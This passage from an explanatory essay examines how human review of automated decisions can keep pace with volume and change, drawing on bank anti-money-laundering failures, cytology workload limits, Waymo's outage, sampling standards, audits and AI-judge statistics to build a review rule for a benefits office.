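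Even the alerts the software did raise were more than the staff could handle. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) reports a backlog of over 70,000 alerts in 2018, when TD Bank handled fewer than 60% of alerts on time. (The bank neither admits nor denies the parts of this order that go beyond its guilty plea.) When a senior executive raised concerns in 2019, the head of anti-money-laundering replied partly with a plan to scale back "review or investigative rigor" and spend less analyst time on each case. With C fixed and V growing, the bank tried to reduce L.

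The bank cleared this backlog by 2020 through hiring, overtime, contractors and changes in procedure. Finishing more investigations produced more requests to close accounts, which moved the shortage to that stage. Until about the summer of 2019, a single employee reviewed those requests for retail customers. Between 2018 and 2021, customers whose accounts were awaiting closure received more than $5 billion. Funding investigations but not the action that follows them can leave the harm in place. By 2022, headcount had fallen below its 2020 level while alerts kept rising.

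Unlike U.S. Bank's cap, this shortfall was openly reported. For several years, internal reports to this bank's boards showed the alert teams in "red" status. The OCC, internal auditors and three outside consultants all criticised the monitoring, and staff proposed new scenarios that managers rejected or postponed. In 2020, the officer responsible for US compliance regularly received reports that identified one money-laundering network's accounts as outliers. She later said she had not read them carefully because she assumed that other executives were receiving them too. According to FinCEN, her only comment on such reports was to ask for them quarterly instead of monthly.

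The executives also knew what had happened at a bank that fits the description of U.S. Bank. In 2018, the same officer told an oversight committee that another US bank had reached a settlement over abandoning threshold testing, and said that TD Bank tested below the threshold of each of its scenarios. From 2018 to 2022, TD Bank did so for only one of about 40 scenarios.

TD Bank agreed to pay $3.1 billion in total (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). The criminal part was $1.8 billion, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy*. When FinCEN announced its own $1.3 billion penalty, the largest it had ever imposed on a bank, it said TD Bank had failed to report about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions. A shortage of reviewers was only part of the problem. Five employees helped launderers open and keep accounts, and one customer deposited bags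 of cash at the counter in full view of staff.

TD Bank nearly doubled its anti-money-laundering staff in the six months to May 2024. Regulators then tied its growth to the state of its controls. While an order described by the OCC (2024) is in force, the bank's US assets may not exceed their level on 30 September 2024. If the bank misses the agreed deadlines, the OCC can make it reduce those assets by up to 7%, and by up to another 7% for each further year. Before the bank pays a dividend, its board must justify in writing how much it is spending to fix the controls. The asset limit acts on V rather than C, but only loosely, because a bank can process more payments without holding more assets.

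### Cervical smears: a floor and a ceiling

Laboratories that screen for cervical cancer must follow two numerical rules. A trained reader looks at a slide of cells under a microscope and decides whether any are abnormal. Most slides are normal, and a missed abnormality may go unnoticed for years. Congress tightened the law on laboratories in 1988, after newspapers reported that overworked readers were missing cancers.

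Under the federal rules that followed, a laboratory must re-examine at least 10% of the gynaecological slides its readers call negative. No reader may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, which over an eight-hour day leaves 4.8 minutes for each. This limit is an absolute maximum, and laboratories may not use it as a performance target.

The 10% rule and the daily maximum each prevent a problem that the other would allow, as do the review percentage and workload cap in the EDPS's checklist. Without the daily maximum, a laboratory could meet the 10% rule by rushing, and without the 10% rule, it could keep within the maximum but never check its readers' work. Re-examined slides also count towards the daily limit of the person re-examining them, so a laboratory can't assign them to a supervisor who has already reached that limit.

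The laboratory's technical supervisor must also set a personal limit for each reader, based on the results of the 10% re-examination and a comparison with the supervisor's own readings, and reassess it at least every six months. A reader whose results get worse can therefore end up with a limit well below 100. Neither bank was required to reconsider its caps on a schedule or in response to results.

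Re-examining a random 10% of slides catches few individual misses. Even if the second reader recognises 80% of the misses in that sample, the laboratory corrects only 8% of all its misses.

Re-examination is slightly better at comparing readers. Suppose a reader calls 6,600 slides negative in six months and the laboratory re-examines 660 of them. The second reader finds about 5 errors if 1% of the negatives are wrong, and about 11 if 2% are wrong. A supervisor who steps in at 10 errors would identify a reader with the 2% error rate in around 60% of six-month periods. That is useful for setting a workload limit, but lowering the limit afterwards doesn't help patients whose slides were already misread.

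The Wadsworth Center (2016), New York State's public health laboratory, proposed a standard under which laboratories review a random sample of their whole caseload plus cases from patients at increased risk of cervical cancer. Adding the high-risk cases catches more misses per slide reviewed, but the laboratory must separate or weight the two groups before it can estimate how often a reader is wrong.

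### When machines changed the reading

The daily maximum was based on the assumption that a person looked at the whole slide. That stopped being true when imaging devices began to scan slides and pick out the areas most likely to contain abnormal cells. The reader looks at those areas and examines the rest only if something seems wrong.

According to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, the US Food and Drug Administration set a limit of 200 slides a day when it approved the first such device in 2003, twice the manual limit. A second device, approved about five years later, was limited to 170. A flat limit of 200 was a problem because L now depended on the slides. A reader who could dismiss almost all of them after looking at the selected areas had a manageable workload, but one who also had to examine many of them in full could stay under 200 and still do far more work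 than the old rule allowed.

In 2010, federal regulators clarified the count by weighting each slide according to the work it takes. A slide read only in the selected areas counts as half, one read in full without the machine counts as one, and one that needs both counts as one and a half. The total may not exceed 100. If a share s of machine-read slides needs a full reading too, the most that a person can examine in a day is

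100 / (0.5 + s)

If no slides are read in full, this method gives a limit of 200 slides, the same as the device's original flat limit. The limit falls to 125 if 30% are read in full, and to 100 if 50% are. Under the original limit, someone who read 200 slides and examined 30% of them in full would have done the equivalent of reading 160 slides manually.

Laboratories had evidently been interpreting the limits differently. Ann Moriarty, who chaired the College of American Pathologists' cytopathology committee, told CAP Today that the clarification left people "no way to misinterpret the limits".

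The revised count adjusts automatically if a laboratory starts to receive more difficult slides, because s goes up and the number that each reader may examine goes down. It does not adjust for readers who become less attentive because the machine has already chosen where to look. States can also set stricter limits. Revisions that the Wadsworth Center (2026) proposed in August would limit readers in New York to 80 gynaecological slides in a day of at least eight hours, or 6 minutes each.

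A quota is easier to set for cervical screening than for the oversight of a language model, for three reasons. The 10% re-examination checks people's judgements rather than a machine's. Slides are also much more alike than the outputs of an AI agent, which may be a sentence or a log of 200 actions, so a table of weights would be harder to draw up for agents. Finally, regulators had years between one device and the next, whereas a supplier can update a model every few weeks.

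### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

Waymo's robotaxis are a recent AI example, although human review there was limited by the number of people available to answer, not by a published quota. When the driving software is unsure about a situation, it can send a question to a human team that Waymo calls fleet response. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) describes how these agents answer the cars' questions.

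On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, where Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also acknowledges that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog, and that slow responses added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

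The fleet stayed the same size that day, but all the cars began to need reviews more often at the same time. An invented example shows how this can overwhelm a team that normally has more than twice the capacity it needs. Suppose 20 agents each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can handle 40 a minute. If each of 1,000 cars sends one request an hour, about 17 arrive each minute and the agents are idle more than half the time. If each car instead sends a request after every 10 minutes of driving, up to 100 arrive each minute. The queue then grows until about 600 cars are stopped, each waiting about 15 minutes for an answer.

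Stanford CIS, a law school centre that studies technology, points out in an analysis that some stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing a jam could mean freeing particular cars first or several together. Agents who handle each car's request separately may not be able to do that, so adding more agents might help less than expected from the arithmetic.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's explanation, as reported by IoT Insider, is compatible with that view. The company said the disruption had exposed limitations in processes it designed during its early deployment. Frequent requests for confirmation are manageable when a fleet is small, and Waymo apparently kept the practice as its fleet grew. The backlog may not account for every stranded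 car, because the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios.

This shortage was visible without an audit. The cars wait for an answer, so when requests went unanswered, police and other drivers could see the stopped vehicles. At the two banks, transactions that nobody reviewed still went through, so a shortage of reviewers could go unnoticed. The same is true at a benefits office that posts its decisions whether or not anyone has read them.

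During the outage, Waymo told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then began updating the whole fleet to give the cars more context about regional power cuts, Smart Cities Dive reports. If the update works as intended, the cars should need fewer confirmations in the next outage, so the company is at least partly reducing the demand for review instead of hiring enough agents to meet the peak. This approach is sensible if the agents nearly always approved the car's plan. If they often corrected it, fewer requests would mean more mistakes at junctions where the traffic lights are out. The figure of 7,000 crossings doesn't show how often agents corrected the cars, because it combines the cars that asked a person with those that did not.

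## How can review keep pace with change?

U.S. Bank tested transactions below its review cut-off and found suspicious ones year after year, but no rule required it to review more as a result. An organisation can write such a rule in advance. It can also use an AI judge to reduce the number of human labels it needs, move reviewers to the cases where they find the most errors, or give the system less to do.

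### Switching rules in factories

Industrial inspectors have long used rules that depend on what they find. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) is written for inspectors who check a random sample from each batch of goods and reject the batch if the sample has too many defects. The standard also applies to records and administrative procedures, so a benefits office could treat a week's decisions as a batch.

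Inspection starts at a "normal" level and then depends on the results:

- If two batches fail within any five in a row, the inspector switches to tightened inspection. Five accepted batches in a row bring it back to normal.
- After ten accepted batches in a row with few defects, the inspector may switch to reduced inspection, provided production is steady. One rejected batch or an interruption in production ends this.
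- If five batches fail during tightened inspection, acceptance by sampling stops until someone has corrected the cause.

Reduced inspection uses a smaller sample. Tightened inspection usually keeps the sample the same size but allows fewer defects. Poor results therefore lead to a stricter test and eventually a halt, but not necessarily to more reviews.

The department cancelled the standard in 1995, according to EverySpec's *MIL-STD-105E (Notice 1), Military Standard* (1995), but its successors keep the same approach. One of them, *MIL-STD-1916*, allows a return to normal inspection only if the producer has also corrected the cause of the defects. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) also lets inspectors skip some batches when quality has been consistently good, but requires them to apply the rules separately to each production process. By that logic, reviewers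 should not credit a new AI model with the good record of the model it replaces.

The benefits office can calculate how well the rules would work for an AI system, which the standards do not measure. Suppose a week "fails" if its 200 random reviews contain at least 8 errors, and two failures within five weeks trigger tighter inspection. At the usual error rate of 2%, single failures happen by chance two or three times a year, but two within five weeks happen only about once every two years. If the error rate doubles to 4%, the chance that inspection tightens is 58% within three weeks and 87% within five.

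Stopping takes much longer, about ten weeks on average from the doubling if a week fails tightened inspection at 6 errors. By then, the system has made about 2,000 more wrong decisions than usual. This delay does less harm in a factory because a rejected batch does not ship. The benefits office has already posted its letters, unless it holds them until the reviews are finished.

### Audits that continue until the evidence is strong enough

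Election officials in some US states decide how many ballots to check as the evidence comes in. In a risk-limiting audit, they draw paper ballots at random until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If they never get it, they count every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong result.

One common method of auditing an election keeps a running score that starts at 1. If the reported result is 55% to 45%, each ballot for the winner multiplies the score by 0.55/0.5, or 1.1, and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.45/0.5, or 0.9. With a risk limit of 10%, the audit stops when the score reaches 10. If the reported result is right, this takes about 470 ballots on average. The average is about 11,600 ballots for a result of 51% to 49% and about 30 for a result of 70% to 30%.

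As with the precinct audits described earlier, these numbers barely depend on how many people voted, unless the electorate is small. A fixed 10% audit, by contrast, would examine 100,000 ballots in a city where a million people voted, even after a landslide.

The benefits office could use the same method to confirm that its error rate is below 4%. If it expects a rate of 2%, each correct decision multiplies the score by 0.98/0.96, or about 1.02, and each error halves it. With a risk limit of 5%, the office stops reviewing when the score reaches 20.

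| True error rate | Average number of reviews before the audit stops |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | about 180 |
| 1% | about 220 |
| 2% | about 470 |
| 3% | several thousand, if it stops at all |

An audit could confirm a very good system with less than a week's reviews, but a mediocre one could take months. Election officials can accept this because a full hand count is possible and the ballots don't change during the audit. The office would need 1,000 hours to review every decision from one week, and the error rate could change during an audit that lasts several weeks. It would need to set a maximum number of reviews and, if the audit hasn't confirmed the system by then, treat that as a reason to act.

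### Buying labels before choosing an action

A method called Drift2Act combines a variable number of labels with a choice of responses. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, describe three steps:

1. Automatic monitors compare recent inputs and the model's confidence with a reference period. The controller uses them to estimate whether the inputs have changed, the right answers have changed, only one group is affected, or nothing has happened.
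2. The controller requests labels for a random sample of recent outputs and calculates an upper bound on the current error rate. It requests 8 labels when things look stable, 32 when the monitors react or the bound is close to the limit, and 64 when the bound exceeds the limit.
3. If the bound is below the limit, the controller chooses a cheap response, such as adjusting the model's confidence scores. If the bound is above it, the controller hands cases to people and schedules a return to an earlier model or a retraining.

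The researchers simulated this with an error limit of 20%. In one test, a model looked for tumours in tissue images from a series of hospitals, and the images differed between hospitals. In the table, a label costs 0.05 units and a retraining costs 12.

| Response to drift | Time steps above the error limit | Steps to recover | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise an alarm only | 46 | 210 | 3.2 |
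| Retrain on a schedule | 9 | 96 | 41.5 |
| Adapt the model constantly | 3 | 74 | 58.0 |
| Drift2Act without the bound | 7 | 98 | 18.7 |
| Drift2Act | 0 | 62 | 24.6 |

The version closest to a quota requested labels at a fixed rate. It was above the limit for 2 steps and took 76 steps to recover, at almost the same cost as the full method. Concentrating labels around a change seems to help, but the gain over a fixed rate is much smaller than the gain over only raising alarms. Slow labels reduced the benefit. Doubling the delay before labels arrived from 50 steps to 100 increased recovery time from 62 steps to 78.

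The bound itself is too loose for the benefits office. With n labels and a permitted failure probability δ, it adds this margin to the observed error rate:

√(ln(π²n²/(6δ)) / (2n))

For 200 labels and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 19 percentage points. The office would need about 30,000 labels to reduce it to 2 points. The formula requires so many labels because it has to remain valid however often the controller looks at the data, and because it doesn't account for errors being rare.

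The published settings are also hard to reconcile with the formula. Even 64 correct labels out of 64 would give a bound of about 30%, above the 20% limit, so the controller could declare the system safe only by pooling labels from many steps. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the general design than for the guarantee. Lamaakal and colleagues acknowledge that handing cases to people increases those people's workload. This increase comes just when the office needs more reviews.

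### Stretching labels with an AI judge

An AI judge is a second model that assesses the system's outputs. It can assess all 10,000 of the week's decisions without using reviewer time, but some of its assessments may be wrong. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to correct for these errors with a small number of human labels.

Let y be 1 if a reviewer finds a decision wrong and 0 if not, and let f be the judge's verdict on the same decision. The average of f over all N decisions differs from the true error rate by the judge's average mistake, y − f. The office can estimate that mistake from n random reviews and add it back:

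estimated error rate = (average of f over N decisions) + (average of y − f over n reviews)

Suppose the judge flags 230 of the 10,000 decisions, or 2.3%. Human reviewers check 200 decisions and disagree with the judge once, because it flagged a correct decision. The average of y − f is then −1/200, or −0.5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 2.3% − 0.5% = 1.8%.

On average, the first term equals E[f], the mean of the judge's verdicts, and the second equals E[y] − E[f], so their sum equals E[y], the true error rate. This holds however inaccurate the judge is, provided the cases for review are chosen at random and the reviewers are right.

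The judge's quality does affect precision. If the two averages come from separate samples, their variances add up to

Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n

while the variance with human labels alone is Var(y)/n. The first term is tiny because N is large, so what matters is whether y − f varies less than y. At a 2% error rate, Var(y) is 0.02 × 0.98, or 0.0196. If the judge disagrees with people on 0.5% of decisions, Var(y − f) is about 0.005, so each label is worth almost four. With 200 reviews, the standard error falls from 0.99 percentage points to 0.52. Without the judge, the office would need about 730 reviews for the same precision, which would take 73 hours instead of 20.

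When errors are rare, a judge that never flags anything can agree with people on 98% of decisions, yet it is worthless because it leaves the variance unchanged. A judge that disagrees on 5% makes each label worth less than half of an ordinary one. To prevent this, an office can multiply f by a weight in both terms of the estimate. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that a suitable weight guarantees a variance no higher than with human labels alone, and that any fixed weight keeps the estimate unbiased. The office should choose the weight using earlier reviews, since a single week contains too few errors.

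Small samples can also make the error bars far too narrow. If the judge and the reviewers disagree on 0.5% of decisions, a weekly sample of 200 reviews will contain no disagreements 37% of the time, and the estimated variance of y − f will then be zero. The standard formula has the same problem after a week without errors. Combining 12 weeks of reviews would give about 12 disagreements, but only if nothing important has changed in that time.

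### Why the correction needs fresh labels

The basic method assumes that the reviewed decisions and the rest come from the same distribution. If the office applies an old correction to new decisions, the expected estimate is

E_new[f] + E_old[y − f]

The true rate is E_new[f] + E_new[y − f]. The estimate is therefore wrong by exactly the change in the judge's average mistake, and collecting more AI verdicts cannot reduce this bias.

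Suppose 2% of decisions are wrong and the judge also flags 2%, so the correction is zero on average. Then the savings limit falls, and another 2% of decisions are wrong because neither the system nor the judge has been given the new limit. The judge still flags 2%, and the office, using the old correction of zero, estimates 2% when the true rate is 4%. With a million decisions a week, the estimate would look more precise but still be off by two percentage points.

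Fresh reviews fix the bias, but it takes more of them because the judge now disagrees with people on about 2.5% of decisions. Each label is worth only about 1.6 labels used without the judge, instead of almost four. An AI judge therefore saves the most reviews when nothing has changed. An office that uses one to cut its weekly reviews from 200 to 50 would need to be able to increase them again quickly after a change.

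### Moving reviewers to the riskiest cases

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, tested whether AI can redirect experts' effort in breast cancer screening without lowering quality. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each scan. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard procedure or to screening in which an AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read the scan. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings.

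| Result | Two radiologists, no AI | AI-supported |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

The AI-supported group had a significantly higher detection rate without more false alarms. The difference in cancers found between screenings could be due to chance, but the trial showed that the AI-supported procedure was not worse on this measure by more than the trial's preset margin of 20%. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, earlier results from the trial showed a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading workload.

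If the benefits office had two people check every decision, as the EDPS suggests for decisions with a high impact, the same saving would reduce the work from 2,000 hours a week to 1,120, still far more than 20. A radiologist also read every scan in the trial, so its results provide little evidence about the effects of leaving 98% of outputs unread. Some of the improvement may come from the AI's help with detection rather than from redistributing the readings.

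In cancer screening, many missed cases also come to light eventually because they cause symptoms, but wrongly approved benefit claims rarely come to light on their own. An office that uses scores to decide which claims its reviewers check therefore still needs to review some claims at random, and more of them after a change that might have made the scores less reliable.

### Limiting the system

When reviewers can't keep up, an organisation can reduce the work that reaches them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a maximum load per reviewer, beyond which the organisation slows the system, pauses low-priority agents or adds people. It also recommends tracking how long requests wait, how many approvals reviewers give per hour, how long they look at each case, how often they override the system and what share of errors planted to test them they catch. Waiting times alone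 can mislead because a queue also gets shorter when reviewers stop reading carefully.

Suppose the office has promised that a caseworker will confirm every refusal to a family with children, normally 200 a week. If these refusals rise to 300 a week, the office can delay the extra 100 reviews. This works for a short peak, but if the increase lasts, the backlog grows by 100 families every week. The office could instead stop the system from refusing these claims and have staff decide the additional ones.

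Pausing the whole system takes much more staff time. If a caseworker needs 30 minutes to decide a claim from scratch, 10,000 claims a week would take 5,000 hours. Pausing only the failing part may be manageable. In the earlier example, the system wrongly refused ten people a week who had changed their name. If the office can recognise those claims, deciding them by hand takes five hours a week. The office could also return to the previous model, provided the supplier still runs it and the benefit rules haven't changed.

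Under the framework, reviewers also need the authority to stop an agent, revoke its access to tools or reverse its actions. Without it, they may notice a failure but have to wait for a manager while the system keeps running.

A limit has to apply to the quantity that causes the overload. A website that allows each user two submissions a month, for example, can still receive too many if the number of users grows. An office that limits each AI agent to 100 actions a day has the same problem if staff can start as many agents as they like.

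### Costs, missed triggers and shared errors

Review hours can increase only if people are available to work them. Trained caseworkers can switch to reviewing when needed, which avoids paying reviewers to sit idle. Ten caseworkers who each reviewed for four hours a week would provide 40 extra hours. Their own work would fall behind, so this is hardest when claims surge and everyone is already busy. If the office can't find the hours, it should limit the system instead of recording a trigger for extra review that nobody can act on.

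Triggers can also fail to go off. With 200 reviews a week, the alarm at 8 errors misses a doubled error rate in nearly half of weeks, and input monitors can completely miss a change in which answers are correct. But the office knows about many changes in advance, including new benefit rules, expansions and, if its contract requires notice, model updates, so it can increase reviews when they take effect. Even a much larger random audit may still miss faults that affect very few people.

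Managers can also get around a rule, as U.S. Bank did when it replaced its alert cap with a score threshold that had nearly the same effect. An office should therefore set its thresholds before it sees the results, and require a named person to give a written reason for any later change.

AI judges may share the system's errors, especially if both use the same underlying model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that a judge can also be too ready to agree with the system it evaluates. Prediction-powered inference already corrects for this in measurement. If the system and the judge both misread a document, reviewers who read it correctly will record a disagreement, which enters the correction. Shared errors therefore reduce how much human review the method saves, but they do not bias the estimate. The correction fails if reviewers see the judge's verdict first and follow it,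 so they should judge each decision before seeing the verdict. The method also doesn't help find individual errors, because reviewers who check only the decisions a judge flags will never see the errors it shares with the system.

### A review rule for the benefits office

The benefits office could combine these remedies in a rule like this, for a system that normally gets 2% of decisions wrong.

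| What happens | What the office does |
|---|---|
| An ordinary week | Reviews 200 random decisions and 10 seeded errors, which takes 21 hours |
| The supplier replaces the model, the benefit rules change, or the system takes on a new region or kind of claim | Raises the random reviews to 600 a week for at least four weeks |
| Two of the last five ordinary weeks had 8 or more errors | Raises the random reviews to 600 a week and looks for the cause |
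| Reviewers caught fewer than 75 of the last 100 seeded errors | Allows more time per review or shortens review sessions |
| Two reviewed decisions show the same serious fault | Stops automatic decisions on that kind of claim and searches its logs for similar cases |
| Reviewers are more than a week behind | Stops sending automatic refusals until they catch up |
| A week's 600 reviews contain 25 or more errors | Stops all automatic decisions, then returns to the previous model or has staff decide the most urgent claims |

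At 600 reviews a week, the office collects as many labels in four weeks as it would in 12 weeks at the usual 200. It returns to 200 once it has corrected any fault it found and has had four weeks in a row with fewer than 18 errors each. If the error rate is still 2%, the first four weeks will all meet this limit more than 75% of the time. If the system has been fully stopped, it restarts with 600 reviews a week.

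If an update raises the error rate to 5%, the rule has an 85% chance of stopping the system in the first week and a 98% chance within two. If the rate stays at the usual 2%, the rule would stop the system by mistake in fewer than one in 1,000 such weeks. When the rate rises to 5% without warning, the office first has to detect the increase from its 200 reviews. It then takes almost four weeks on average to stop the system, which makes about 1,100 more wrong decisions than usual in that time. With advance notice, it makes about 350 more, so requiring notice of updates in the supplier's contract could prevent hundreds of errors.

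These figures assume that reviewers recognise every error. If they catch only 80%, a true rate of 5% looks like 4%, and the chance of stopping in the first week falls from 85% to 45%. The rule's result therefore depends on the reviewers as well as the system. An AI judge can make the weekly estimates more precise, but only errors found by people count towards the thresholds, because the judge is least reliable just after a change.

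Random reviews correct few errors, so any hours for targeted review must be added to the hours already spent on random review. The office would also need to adjust the thresholds based on the error rate it can accept, which is a decision about how much harm to claimants is tolerable, not a statistical one.

With four model updates a year and no other triggers, the rule requires about 1,730 hours of review a year, compared with 3,170 for 600 reviews every week. If the supplier updates the model every four weeks, the office never gets back to 200 reviews a week and the saving disappears. It then has to plan for 61 hours a week or persuade the supplier to update less often.
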